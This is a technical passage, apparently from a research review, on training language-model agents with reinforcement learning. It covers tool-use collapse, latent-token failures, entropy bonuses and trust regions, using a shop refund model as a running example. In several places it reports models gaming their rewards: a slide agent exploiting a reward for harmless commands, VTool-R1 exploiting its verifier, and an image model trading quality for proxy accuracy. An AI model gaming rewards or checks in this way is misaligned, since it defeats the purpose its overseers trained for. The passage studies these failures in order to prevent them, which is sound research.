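The agent in *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had the opposite problem. It was based on Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and video as well as text. It saw up to 64 frames from a long video and could call a tool to look more closely at chosen stretches. After a warm-up on 97,000 examples, 30% of them with tool calls, the team trained it using GRPO, with rewards for a correct answer and for correct format. The model's tool calls fell from 2.5 per attempt at the start of GRPO to none by step 7.

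This run apparently had a KL penalty, since the team lists a weight of 0.01 among its settings, but that weight would have been too small to matter. If the warmed-up model skipped the tool in 10% of attempts, a policy that always skips it would diverge by only 2.3 nats and incur a penalty of 0.023, while a correct answer earned up to one point. The same weight would have penalized the slide agent's loop heavily, because the loop required an unlikely choice on each of 35 turns, whereas skipping a tool takes only one fairly likely choice.

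The reward had no obvious loophole either, because it compared the model's answers with correct ones. But 64 frames were often enough to answer the question, so attempts that used the tool scored no better than attempts that didn't. Yang and colleagues tried giving the model a random number of frames between 4 and 64, which made some questions hard to answer without a closer look. Adding this to the plain run raised the average number of tool calls per attempt from 0.02 to 1.36.

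The format also broke down. When the model sampled its outputs during training, it often wrote tool calls in a different syntax or failed to close them. The share of outputs with a complete, readable tool call fell from 47% after the warm-up to 18% at step 9. Varying the number of frames did not improve the format. The team also fixed the opening words of every response and rewarded the model for closing its reasoning block. With the full method, the share reached 53% at step 19, while fixing the opening alone left it at 10%. These percentages are rough because they come from samples of 56 outputs, or 166 for the warmed-up model. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes a related failure in which training over-amplifies control tokens.

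Tool-call counts from training can understate how often a model uses the tool in testing. Even with the full method, the model averaged only 0.21 calls per training attempt, but when the team tested it by always taking the most likely token, it used the tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every test set. The plain run's model may also have used the tool more in testing than in training, but the team gives no test figure for it.

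A model with little experience of a tool may never start using it. Under the same training settings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model with a weaker habit of calling tools, kept its format nearly perfect but made no tool calls in 520 steps. Training cannot reinforce a call that the model never tries, and a penalty for moving away from such a model would discourage tool calls further.

### Rewards for using visual tools

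Other visual agents have learned to use tools too little or too much. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) reports that collapse and abnormal rates of tool calling are frequent in this kind of training. In *S1-VL* (2026), a system for scientific images, the tool part of the reward gave full marks to an attempt with no tool calls, and the policy learned never to make one. Its developers fixed this without adding a constraint on the policy. They changed the reward to give no marks for zero calls, full marks for one and fewer for more, with a bonus for making any call. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model also drifted toward answering without tools. The researchers suspect this was partly because its reward was 80% accuracy and 20% format, with nothing for tool use.

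Rewarding tool calls can cause the reverse problem. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus for successful tool use, and the share of attempts with a tool call rose from about 20% to 100%. When *VTool-R1* (2025) added a similar bonus, the model began to exploit the verifier to trigger a success signal.

The absence of a KL penalty does not by itself cause collapse. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B to crop and enlarge parts of still images, with the KL weight set to zero and rewards only for correct final answers. Accuracy kept rising over 1,600 updates, and both models were still calling the tool at the end. About 80% of the training questions came from collections built mostly around high-resolution images, where enlarging a detail often helps. That may explain why these agents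 kept using their tool when the video agent stopped, though the two studies also differ in batch size, data and warm-up.

The models trained stably but did not learn much about the tool. When Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL without the tool, training with it had raised the model's accuracy from 53.0% to 68.1%, while a copy trained without it reached 67.8%. They also inspected 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL kept getting wrong without calling the tool, and judged that the model should have called it on 82 of them. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL call it more often, which corrected more wrong answers but also made more right answers wrong.

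### Latent tokens that the model cannot continue from

Latent reasoning offers much less to exploit when a program checks the final answer, but training can still break down. *Latent-GRPO* (2026) studies models whose latent token is a weighted average of the vectors for the ten most likely next words or word pieces. It builds on Zheng and Lee's *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which adds random noise to each candidate's log probability before computing the weights. Training treats the noise as the action. Because the noise has a known distribution, the algorithm can compute a likelihood for each latent token.

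A model can continue sensibly only from vectors similar to those in its earlier training. Sampling text keeps its inputs close to those vectors, because every token it feeds back appeared many times in training. Adding noise to a continuous vector can produce an input unlike any in training. The model computes the next vector from that input, sampling adds more noise, and the errors build up until the model keeps generating without ever finishing.

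These failed attempts also distort what the model learns from attempts that finish. Suppose four attempts finish, two of them correct. With rewards of 1 and 0, the correct attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If four more attempts reach the length limit and receive a reward of 0, the correct attempts' advantage rises to 1.73 and the wrong ones' changes from −1 to −0.58. To prevent this, *Latent-GRPO* excludes attempts that reach the length limit from the mean and standard deviation, and gives them an advantage of zero.

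The second problem arises when a question has more than one correct solution. To work out 12 × 15, one can compute 12 × 10 = 120 and add 60, or double 15 to get 30 and multiply by 6. A model that writes text picks one of these. A latent model without noise has to produce a single first vector, and if training rewards both solutions, that vector can move toward a point between them. The average of 120 and 30 is 75, which is not a useful first step in either solution. Similarly, the model may be unable to reach any correct answer from the average of two good vectors.

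Averaging does the most damage at the first step, where every attempt starts from the same prompt. At later steps, the attempts have different histories, so the model can give each its own next vector. *Latent-GRPO* therefore lets only one correct attempt, the one with the highest average likelihood, update the first latent token, and lets all of them update the later tokens.

The paper also describes a third problem, in the direction of the updates. For each candidate word, the update is proportional to

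$$A\left(1-e^{-\Delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is initially the noise added to that word. If $\Delta$ is negative, a correct attempt makes the word less likely, and under the noise distribution used this happens about 37% of the time. It is not obvious that this is an error. If lowering a word's weight led to a correct answer, an ordinary policy gradient should lower it further. Still, making all the noise positive, with a matching change to the updates, had the largest effect of the changes that the researchers tested. Without it, performance dropped sharply and then collapsed.

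The full method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on four hard benchmarks from 26.95 to 41.72. *SofT-GRPO* lowered it to 24.38, and standard GRPO applied to the latent model collapsed every time. Removing the rule about the first token moderately hurt performance on easy problems and made training very unstable on hard ones. The researchers did not report a separate test of the rule that excludes unfinished attempts.

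The KL penalty cannot explain the difference between the two latent methods, because both objectives include one. *Latent-GRPO* never varies the penalty's weight, so a stronger penalty might have kept the vectors in the usable region. It might not have solved the averaging problem, since a point between two familiar vectors can be close to both. Zheng and Lee later tried to keep the vectors usable by decoding the latent tokens and rewarding the model when the decoded content is consistent.

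These results apply to models that feed back averages of word vectors. Some models instead feed back their raw internal states. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) claims the first successful use of group-relative training on that design, so there is much less evidence about how such training fails there.

### Which failure each run showed

| Run | Failure | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Slide agent | Both | No run with a KL penalty or a repaired reward |
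| Chemistry agent, recall reward | Exploitation | A precision term in the reward was enough |
| Video agent | Collapse | Varying the frames restored tool calls; a format reward helped restore valid structure |
| Latent reasoning | Collapse | Changing the noise and the first-token update stabilized training |

The slide agent exploited the reward for harmless commands, and its behavior then narrowed to a single tool. The chemistry agent failed to answer because it was rewarded for making calls regardless of its answers, although the failure looks like collapse. Yang and colleagues call the video agent's behavior reward hacking, but collapse seems the better description. The agent was giving up a tool that its reward gave it little incentive to keep using, and many of its answers without the tool were correct.

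None of these four studies reports the same run with and without a KL penalty, so they cannot show that a missing penalty caused any of the failures, though it probably contributed in the slide agent's case. The chemistry result shows that a better reward can stop exploitation without a reference policy, at least when each question comes with an answer key of correct tool calls, which the online shop lacks for its refunds.

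## Entropy bonuses

The online shop has neither a tested reference policy for refunds nor an answer key, so it might turn to a constraint that needs neither of them. An entropy bonus rewards a policy for spreading its choices out. The entropy of a policy over $N$ actions is

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\log N$ if it takes every action equally often. Training then maximizes expected reward plus $\tau H(\pi)$. The number $\tau$, known as the temperature, sets how much reward a nat of entropy is worth.

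This is equivalent to a KL penalty. Let $U$ be the uniform policy, which gives each action a probability of $1/N$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,U)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{1/N}=\log N-H(\pi).$$

The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from the uniform policy $U$ over $N$ actions is $\log N - H(\pi)$, where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of $\pi$. When $N$ is fixed, $\log N$ is constant, so adding $\tau H(\pi)$ to the objective has the same effect as subtracting $\tau$ times this divergence. An entropy bonus therefore has a reference policy, which is the uniform policy.

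If the shop's model can only pay or refuse, this is the reference that pays half of all claims without receipts. Training with that reference led to a model that pays 98% of them.

### What the bonus provides without data

The bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so engineers can apply it to a new action head from the first training step. At the optimum, every action keeps some probability, so training keeps sampling alternatives and can reveal that one is better.

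*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) shows that, for a softmax policy, the gradient of expected reward, which determines how training changes the policy, is never larger than twice the policy's entropy. A policy that has lost its entropy has therefore almost stopped learning, even if its behavior is poor. The slide-making agent reached this point once it only reviewed its deck. An entropy bonus would have pushed it somewhat toward other tools, because the bonus does not depend on a difference in reward.

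An entropy bonus can also make a policy more robust. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) studies agents that must stay out of failure states, such as the bottom of a cliff. Where only $k$ actions keep the agent safe, a safe policy has an entropy of at most $\log k$. Near the edge $k$ is small, so rewarding entropy along the route encourages the agent to keep its distance. Raising the temperature moved the agent's most likely path farther from the cliff but also made the trip longer. Agents that took the most likely actions under such policies also withstood stronger random disturbances than they had met in training.

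This result depends on a constraint or penalty that identifies the failures. Massiani and colleagues prove that large enough penalties can approximate a strict ban to any desired accuracy. Without a constraint or penalty, the bonus rewards the agent for keeping some probability on walking off the cliff, as it does for any other action. The shop would first have to identify and penalize bad refunds, which a star rating does not do.

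### How the number of actions changes the policy

A uniform reference depends on what counts as one action. *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) shows the consequences with a small problem. From the starting state, one action leads straight to the end, and the other leads to a second state with $n$ ways to reach the end. All $n+1$ paths earn the same reward $r$.

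At the second state the policy can choose evenly among $n$ actions and collect a bonus of $\tau\log n$, so going there is worth $r+\tau\log n$ and the direct path only $r$. The optimal policy takes the direct path with probability

$$\frac{e^{r/\tau}}{e^{r/\tau}+e^{(r+\tau\log n)/\tau}}=\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Lowering the temperature does not help, because it cancels out. As the number of options in the second state grows, the policy's probability of taking a path that is just as good as the others approaches zero.

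Suppose the shop's model first chooses whether to refuse a claim or refund it, and a refund can be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 200. If customers rated every outcome equally, the model would refuse one claim in 201. If the payment system began to accept amounts in cents, the model would refuse one in 20,001, even though customers' ratings had not changed. At a temperature of 0.25, refusing would have to score 1.3 points more than any refund for the model to refuse half the time, or 2.5 points more with amounts in cents.

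An entropy bonus and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy can differ here, because $\log N$ varies between states. When the bonus is summed over an episode, its reference policy makes every complete path equally likely, at least when actions have predictable results. The KL penalty, applied at each step, subtracts $\log N$ from the entropy bonus in each state, so the second state earns nothing extra for its number of actions, and the policy takes the direct path half the time.

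Mohammadpour and colleagues propose a different correction. They define the range of a regularizer (the entropy or divergence term in the objective) as the gap between its largest and smallest values over all possible policies. For entropy over $N$ actions, the range is $\log N$. They divide the temperature in each state by that state's range, which makes the regularizer "decoupled" from the number of actions. The second state then adds a bonus of at most $\tau$, whatever $n$ is. The starting state has two actions, so its temperature is $\tau/\log 2$. A bonus of $\tau$ therefore doubles the odds of going to the second state, and the policy takes the direct path with probability 1/3 for any $n$ above one.

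They also tested an agent that must cross a grid of several dimensions and loses one point per step until it arrives. Each dimension adds two actions, a step forward and a step back. With a temperature of 0.4, the time to finish became very large above six dimensions, where the bonus for acting randomly exceeds the one-point penalty. In six dimensions there are 12 actions, and choosing among them at random earns a bonus of $0.4\log 12\approx0.99$ per step. In seven dimensions there are 14, and the bonus is 1.06, so the agent gains more by wandering than by arriving. Dividing the bonus by $\log N$, where $N$ is the number of actions, caps it at 0.4 per step in any number of dimensions.

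In a drug-design task where an agent builds molecules from fragments, the number of available actions varies between partial molecules. The ordinary entropy bonus favored partial molecules with many possible continuations. With the decoupled version, the agent found molecules with higher median reward and a greater number of distinct good ones.

The correction equalizes the strength of the bonus between states, but the policy within a state still depends on how the actions are counted. If the shop listed one refusal and 200 refunds in a single menu, dividing the temperature by $\log 201$ would make the policy follow the ratings more closely. But if all the actions were rated equally, it would still refuse only one time in 201. To avoid this, someone has to decide that the 200 refunds are variants of one choice.

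### Units and coordinates for continuous actions

For continuous actions, such as motor commands, an integral replaces the sum in the definition of entropy, and the result can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$. Expressing a command in millimeters instead of meters therefore adds $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats, to its entropy without changing what the robot does.

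A constant shift does no harm in a single decision, but it can matter when an algorithm has a target entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which is widely used in robotics, automatically adjusts its temperature to keep the entropy above a target. The usual target is minus the number of action dimensions, so −1 for a single motor. If commands run from −1 to 1, the maximum entropy is 0.69 and the target is easy to reach. If they run from −0.005 to 0.005, the maximum is −4.6, so no policy can reach the target and the temperature grows without limit. When Mohammadpour and colleagues shrank the action range of simulated robots, the temperature became very high and learning failed.

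One alternative sets the target entropy a fixed fraction of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of the uniform policy, so the target adjusts when the units of the commands change. When commands range from −1 to 1, a fraction of about 0.77 gives results similar to those from the usual target.

This solves the problem with units, but other changes of coordinates also change which policy counts as uniform. Suppose refunds can be any amount from 1 to 1,000 dollars. About 10% of refunds are below 100 dollars under a policy that is uniform in dollars, compared with two thirds under a policy that is uniform in the logarithm of the amount.

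Rotations are a harder case, because every way of writing a rotation as a list of numbers has some defect. Quaternions, for example, use four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same rotation. A policy that chooses between a quaternion and its negative with equal probability has $\log 2$ nats of entropy, even though it always makes the same movement.

Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to turn an object to a target orientation using several representations of rotation. Raising the entropy coefficient made the agents' outputs larger without making quaternion or matrix rotations more varied. The simulator limited how far the object could turn in one step, so commands beyond that limit controlled only the direction of the turn. Random noise changes the direction of a long vector less than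 that of a short one, so the turns became more consistent as the measured entropy rose.

The effect was worst with sparse rewards, where the agent's only feedback was the loss of a point for each step, out of 50, that it spent away from the target. With rotations written as matrices, SAC averaged −29.4 points, while TD3, which explores with added noise and has no entropy term, averaged −6.4. When the reward instead measured the remaining angle at every step, both averaged −4.7. Schuck and colleagues explain that SAC learned to maximize entropy before its reward estimates could guide it, and never recovered. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the bonus. However, the gap nearly vanished (−7.9 for SAC and −6.9 for TD3) when actions were small turns relative to the current orientation, scaled to the permitted range, because a wider spread of numbers then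 does produce a wider spread of rotations.

### Leakage into the tail of a vocabulary

A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, but only a few tokens make sense at any point. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that in Qwen2.5-7B, on average fewer than five of 152,064 tokens have a probability above one in a million. Spreading the probability evenly over five sensible tokens gives 1.6 nats of entropy, while spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary gives 11.9, so most of the available bonus comes from giving probability to tokens that make no sense.

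Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, describe how this damages long answers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability that the policy gives to invalid tokens at each step. If one invalid token ruins an answer, the chance that an answer of $T$ tokens survives is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

If invalid tokens have a total probability of $\varepsilon=0.001$ at each step, which is less than one part in a hundred million for each invalid token, 97% of 32-token answers contain no invalid tokens. This falls to 60% for 512-token answers and about 1.7% for 4,096-token answers.

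Huang and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained the model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. They varied the bonus coefficient and the maximum answer length. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to training without a bonus.

| Task and maximum length | Coefficient 0.0001 or 0.001 | Coefficient 0.01 |
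|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 512 tokens | Gain | Not stated |
| Mathematics, 4,096 tokens or more | Loss | Loss |
| Countdown, 32 tokens | Gain | Loss of 30.0 points |
| Countdown, 512 tokens | No gain at 0.0001; loss of 0.9 points at 0.001 | Loss of 64.1 points |

The model trained without a bonus solved 64.12% of the longer Countdown puzzles, so the strongest bonus left it solving almost none.

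The results are consistent with tail leakage but do not measure $\varepsilon$. With a coefficient of 0.001 and up to 8,192 tokens, mathematics accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so either the leak was far smaller than one in a thousand or the model recovered from most bad tokens. The researchers tested their models with a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. Unless the distribution had become very flat, tail tokens would not have appeared in the tests, and the damage must have come mainly from what the model learned in training. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same coefficient improved accuracy on the two tasks by 0.14 and 0.22 points.

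Larger coefficients can quickly make a model unusable. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coefficient of 0.005, and its entropy had exploded by step 40. On an example problem, the distribution over first tokens was nearly uniform and the answer was mostly meaningless. A coefficient of 0.001 avoided the explosion but barely controlled entropy, and the policy still narrowed early.

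An entropy bonus pushes only slightly on any single rare token, because in a softmax policy the push shrinks with the token's probability. But the model computes all its probabilities with shared weights, so a change that flattens the distribution in one position probably flattens it in many others. Sampling a rare token also makes the next position more uncertain, which may explain why entropy rises so suddenly once it starts rising.

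An entropy bonus coefficient that is safe for one dataset may be unsafe for another. *Magistral* reports training a 3-billion-parameter model with the same bonus on two datasets. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but exploded when the data included both mathematics and code. *Magistral* dropped the bonus and controlled entropy by adjusting the clip on each update. A shop that adds a refund tool to a working model also changes the model's training data, so it can't assume that the old coefficient will still work.

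Shen also bounds the reward that an entropy-regularized policy can lose compared with the best policy, but the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. If only one response is optimal, one term of the bound is $\tau T\log N$. In one of Shen's experiments the coefficient $\tau$ was 0.002 and the maximum length $T$ was 3,072 tokens, so the term is about 73, while a correct answer typically earns one point. In practice the model trained with the bonus did about as well as the one without, averaging 45.2% compared with 45.0% over six mathematics benchmarks.

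A small action head avoids most of these problems. If the shop's model picks one of ten refund levels once per conversation, there is no huge tail of unlikely actions and no long sequence over which errors can build up. This is closer to the games and robotics tasks where entropy bonuses have worked well.

### Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens

Several fixes keep the bonus but apply it only among tokens that are already plausible under the model. Huang and colleagues compute entropy over the two most likely tokens, or over the smallest set of tokens that holds 99% of the probability. They rescale the probabilities within the set to add up to one, so moving probability to tokens outside it doesn't increase the bonus. They also multiply the bonus by the ratio of $\log N$ for the full vocabulary to $\log N$ for the set, where $N$ is the number of tokens. This resembles Mohammadpour and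 colleagues' correction for the number of actions.

With the 99% set, accuracy was higher than without a bonus by 1.24 points in mathematics and 2.84 in Countdown for the smaller model, and by 0.75 and 2.92 for the larger one. Widening the set to 99.9% in the smaller model's Countdown run lowered accuracy from 66.96% to 65.7%, as expected if the extra tokens were mostly noise.

Shen's method, AEnt, leaves the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary out of the entropy bonus and adjusts the bonus's coefficient to keep the entropy of the remaining tokens within a chosen range. In one experiment, its models averaged 46.8% on the six benchmarks, compared with 45.2% for the ordinary bonus. In another, the averages were 64.4% and 62.5%. In an artificial problem Shen built with 100,000 actions, the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but only the restricted bonus helped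 when five or fewer were.

Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, makes three changes to the entropy bonus. It computes entropy only over likely tokens, and only at the positions where the model is most uncertain. These positions often hold words such as "Then" that begin a new line of reasoning. SIREN also replaces the open-ended bonus with a penalty on the squared difference between the current entropy and its value at the start of training. The next table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, for single answers and for the most common of several answers.

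| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Most common answer | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No entropy term | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary bonus, coefficient 0.001 | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| SIREN | 54.6 | 46.1 |
| SIREN without the likely-token limit | 49.2 | 43.1 |
| SIREN without the position limit | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| SIREN without the starting-entropy target | 44.3 | 30.6 |

Removing the starting-entropy target was the most harmful change. Without it, entropy rose too high even with a coefficient of 0.0001 and the bonus still limited to likely tokens.

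All three methods work by restoring part of what a reference policy supplied, using information from a model that is already competent. Shen states that the least likely tokens are unlikely to be optimal because the model has already been trained before reinforcement learning begins. SIREN relies on the starting model for both its ranking of tokens and a healthy level of entropy.

A new action head with random weights doesn't contain this information. If it assigns equal probability to one refusal and 200 refunds, the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability contains 199 of the 201 actions, so the restricted bonus is almost the same as the ordinary one. Limiting the set to two actions would leave an arbitrary pair. The starting entropy would be close to its maximum, so SIREN's target would keep the policy choosing almost at random.

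The repairs are more useful when the model writes its refund command as text, because limiting the bonus to likely tokens should protect the syntax. But 20 and 2,000 may both be likely amounts, and the bonus would encourage the model to keep trying both. The shop could specify which amounts are permitted, for example only those up to the price paid. This would help because it adds knowledge that the new head lacks.

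In latent reasoning, an entropy bonus can outweigh the reward for a correct answer because the vectors have so many dimensions. If a model adds Gaussian noise of a fixed width to its vectors, their entropy is also fixed and the bonus has no effect. If the model learns the width, doubling it adds $\log 2$ nats per dimension, or about 2,800 nats for a vector with 4,096 components. At a coefficient of 0.001, this adds 2.8 points to the reward, which is usually more than a correct answer adds. The extra noise also produces the kind of unfamiliar vectors that latent models fail to continue from.

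Hu and colleagues avoid ranking tokens. During training they add a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10, to half of the prompts. The objective rewards entropy on the ordinary prompts at half weight and penalizes it on the seeded ones. The model can therefore become confident within each answer while different seeds lead to different lines of reasoning. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised average scores on five benchmarks by 0.2 to 4.0 points across four models. The method still assumes that the model's different lines of reasoning are mostly sensible, whereas in an untrained head the seeds could just as well produce different arbitrary habits.

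### Whether an entropy bonus reduces exploitation

These language-model experiments show how entropy bonuses affect variety and accuracy, but they provide little evidence about reward exploitation. Shen, Jiang and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, which offer few opportunities to exploit the reward. Huang and colleagues exclude reward hacking from their study and treat the reward as the true objective.

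In one task, they trained a model to give helpful answers, as scored by a learned reward model, and their restricted bonus raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.88. The scores ranged from −3.5 to 4.0, so the new average was close to the top. The same reward model was used for training and testing, so the gain could reflect better answers or better exploitation of the reward model.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some protection. For any reference policy, the penalized objective equals the expected reward under the worst error from a certain set:

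$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\min_{\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta],\qquad \sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

Here $\Delta(a)$ is the amount by which the proxy overstates the value of action $a$. The condition limits each overstatement to $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a))$, so the penalty guards against larger errors on actions that the reference rarely takes. With a weight of 0.25 and a frozen model that pays 1% of claims without receipts as the reference, the limit for paying is 1.15 points. With a uniform reference over paying and refusing, it is only 0.17. Adding more actions to the uniform reference raises the limit equally for every action, so the bonus gives no more protection against overstated ratings for ruinous refunds than for fair ones.

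The bonus can also increase exploitation. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the faulty checker accepted one right and one wrong answer to each problem, and the wrong ones started with about 13% of the probability on accepted answers. The optimal policy under a KL penalty toward the starting model keeps that share, but under an entropy bonus it rises to 50%, because both answers earn the same reward and the uniform reference gives them equal probability. If the checker accepted nine wrong answers to each problem along with the right one, the share would be 90%.

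The bonus helps when exploits are few and good actions are many. Suppose one odd phrase makes the shop's rating form record an extra point, while 1,000 ordinary replies all earn the same rating. Without a bonus, the optimal policy always uses the phrase. With a temperature of 0.25, the phrase is 55 times as likely as any one ordinary reply, so the policy uses it about 5% of the time. The ratio of good actions to exploits is less favorable for a false refund claim, because the menu has 200 ways to pay it and only one way to refuse.

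## Trust regions and moving references

An entropy bonus compares the policy with a uniform one, which contains no knowledge about refunds. The shop could also compare the policy with the version of the model that handled the latest batch of conversations. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from that version. It needs no tested reference, so engineers can apply it to a new action head from the first training step. The clip used in the GRPO runs described earlier is a simple form of trust region.

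### Why each update has to stay small

In each round of training, the algorithm searches for a policy that would score higher than the current one. It has no data from the new policy yet, so it must estimate the new policy's reward from conversations the current one produced.

It does this by reweighting them. If the old policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ took an action 10% of the time in some situation $s$, and the new policy $\pi$ would take it 12% of the time, the algorithm counts that action 1.2 times. The weight is the probability ratio

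$$\rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)}.$$

Reweighting corrects for the new policy's choices in situations that the old policy reached, but the new policy may reach others. Suppose the shop's old model asked for a photo of the damaged goods in 1% of conversations. If a new model always asked, all of its conversations would involve photos, but only about ten in a batch of 1,000 old conversations do.

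Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, bound the resulting error for language models. They measure a step by its total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Let $D_{\max}$ be the largest such distance between the old and new policies in any situation, $T$ the number of tokens in a response, $R$ the reward and $\xi$ the largest absolute value that $R$ can take. With $J$ as the expected reward, without any penalty,

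$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\!\left[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\right]-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2.$$

The first term on the right is the gain estimated from old data, and the second is the most that this estimate can exceed the true gain. Halving a small step roughly halves the estimated gain but cuts the possible error to a quarter. So if the estimated gain rises at all in some direction, a small enough step in that direction must raise the reward.

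The bound is much too strict to use for choosing step sizes. With rewards of at most 1, responses of 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.01, the error term is about 200. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a distance of about 0.0002. The error term is zero for a policy that takes a single action per episode, because there are no later situations to change. Such a policy still benefits from small steps, but only because estimates from a finite batch are noisy.

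### TRPO and PPO

Schulman and colleagues used an earlier form of this bound to design trust region policy optimization (TRPO) in 2015. In each round, the algorithm estimates every action's advantage, here measured against the policy's average reward in the same situation. TRPO then looks for the policy with the highest estimated gain among those within a fixed distance of the current one. The distance can be total variation or KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality,

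$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

turns a limit on KL into a limit on total variation. A KL limit of 0.01 nats, for example, keeps total variation below about 0.07.

Solving this constrained problem takes second-order information, which describes how the slope of the objective changes, and this is hard to compute for large networks. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the constraint and changes the objective instead. For an action with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, PPO maximizes

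$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr),$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Take an action that had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 12% and is flat beyond that, so this action gives training no reason to go further. If its advantage is negative, the objective goes flat below 8%. Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided. If a good action's probability has slipped to 7%, the objective still favors raising it.

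The clip is looser than TRPO's constraint. Because all actions share the network's weights, updates for other actions can push this action's probability past 12%. If the old policy is an exact copy of the current one, every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a new batch, so the clip has no effect until the algorithm takes another step on the same batch.

### Speed and total distance

A trust region limits how far the policy can move in each update but not how far it can move in total, because each new policy becomes the center of the next region. A hundred updates that each move the policy by a total variation distance of 0.01 can take it to a distance of 1 from the starting policy, where the two have no actions in common. A few dozen clipped updates can be enough to reach an exploit.

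The guarantee of improvement also applies to whatever reward the algorithm trains on. If that reward is a star rating, a perfect trust region ensures that ratings rise with every update, even when an update teaches the model to pay false claims.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) give an example from image generation in *GARDO*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from text prompts, to render requested words legibly. The proxy reward was text accuracy, measured by a program that reads the words in the image. The run had no KL penalty, but it had a clip of 0.0001 on each step of image generation. This value is not comparable with 0.2 for text tokens, because the actions are very different. After 600 training steps, text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93, but the score from HPSv3, a separate model that predicts human preferences, fell from 9.70 to 8.11, and the images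 became less varied. The slide-making agent that ended up only reviewing its deck was also trained with a clip.

If a head starts from an arbitrary distribution, a KL penalty toward that distribution pulls the policy back to it throughout training. A trust region avoids this because it moves with the policy. It also avoids the dependence on units and coordinates that entropy bonuses have. Rewriting a refund in cents, or as a logarithm, changes the old and new densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

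However, small steps help only if the policy starts out well. If the frozen model refuses most false claims, small steps keep early checkpoints close to that behavior and give the shop time to notice a problem. A randomly initialized head picks absurd refunds from the start, so moving away from them slowly offers no protection.

For latent vectors, the allowed step depends on the width $\sigma$ of the added noise, as a KL penalty does. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the average vector can move by about $0.14\sigma$ per update.

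### Ratios and shifts in probability

PPO's clip is based on the probability ratio $\rho$ between the new and old policies for one sampled action. Averaged over the old policy's actions, $|\rho-1|$ is twice the total variation distance between the policies, so a single ratio gives a noisy estimate of that distance. With a large vocabulary, the estimate is also misleading. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a rare token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%. This moves less than one percentage point of probability, but the ratio is 100, far outside the clip's range. When a common token drops from 99% to 80%, 19 points move, yet the ratio of 0.81 is within the range.

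Their alternative, DPPO, keeps the one-sided rule but blocks an update when the sampled token's probability has changed by more than a fixed amount. Another version uses KL. They tested DPPO by training a small reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should end up near 100% on those problems. DPPO came close, while methods without a trust region collapsed even at a very low learning rate.

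Very few updates caused the collapse. Blocking updates that cut the probability of a token in a failed answer by 50 percentage points or more was enough to prevent it, and these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. Blocking only cuts of 80 points or more did not prevent it.

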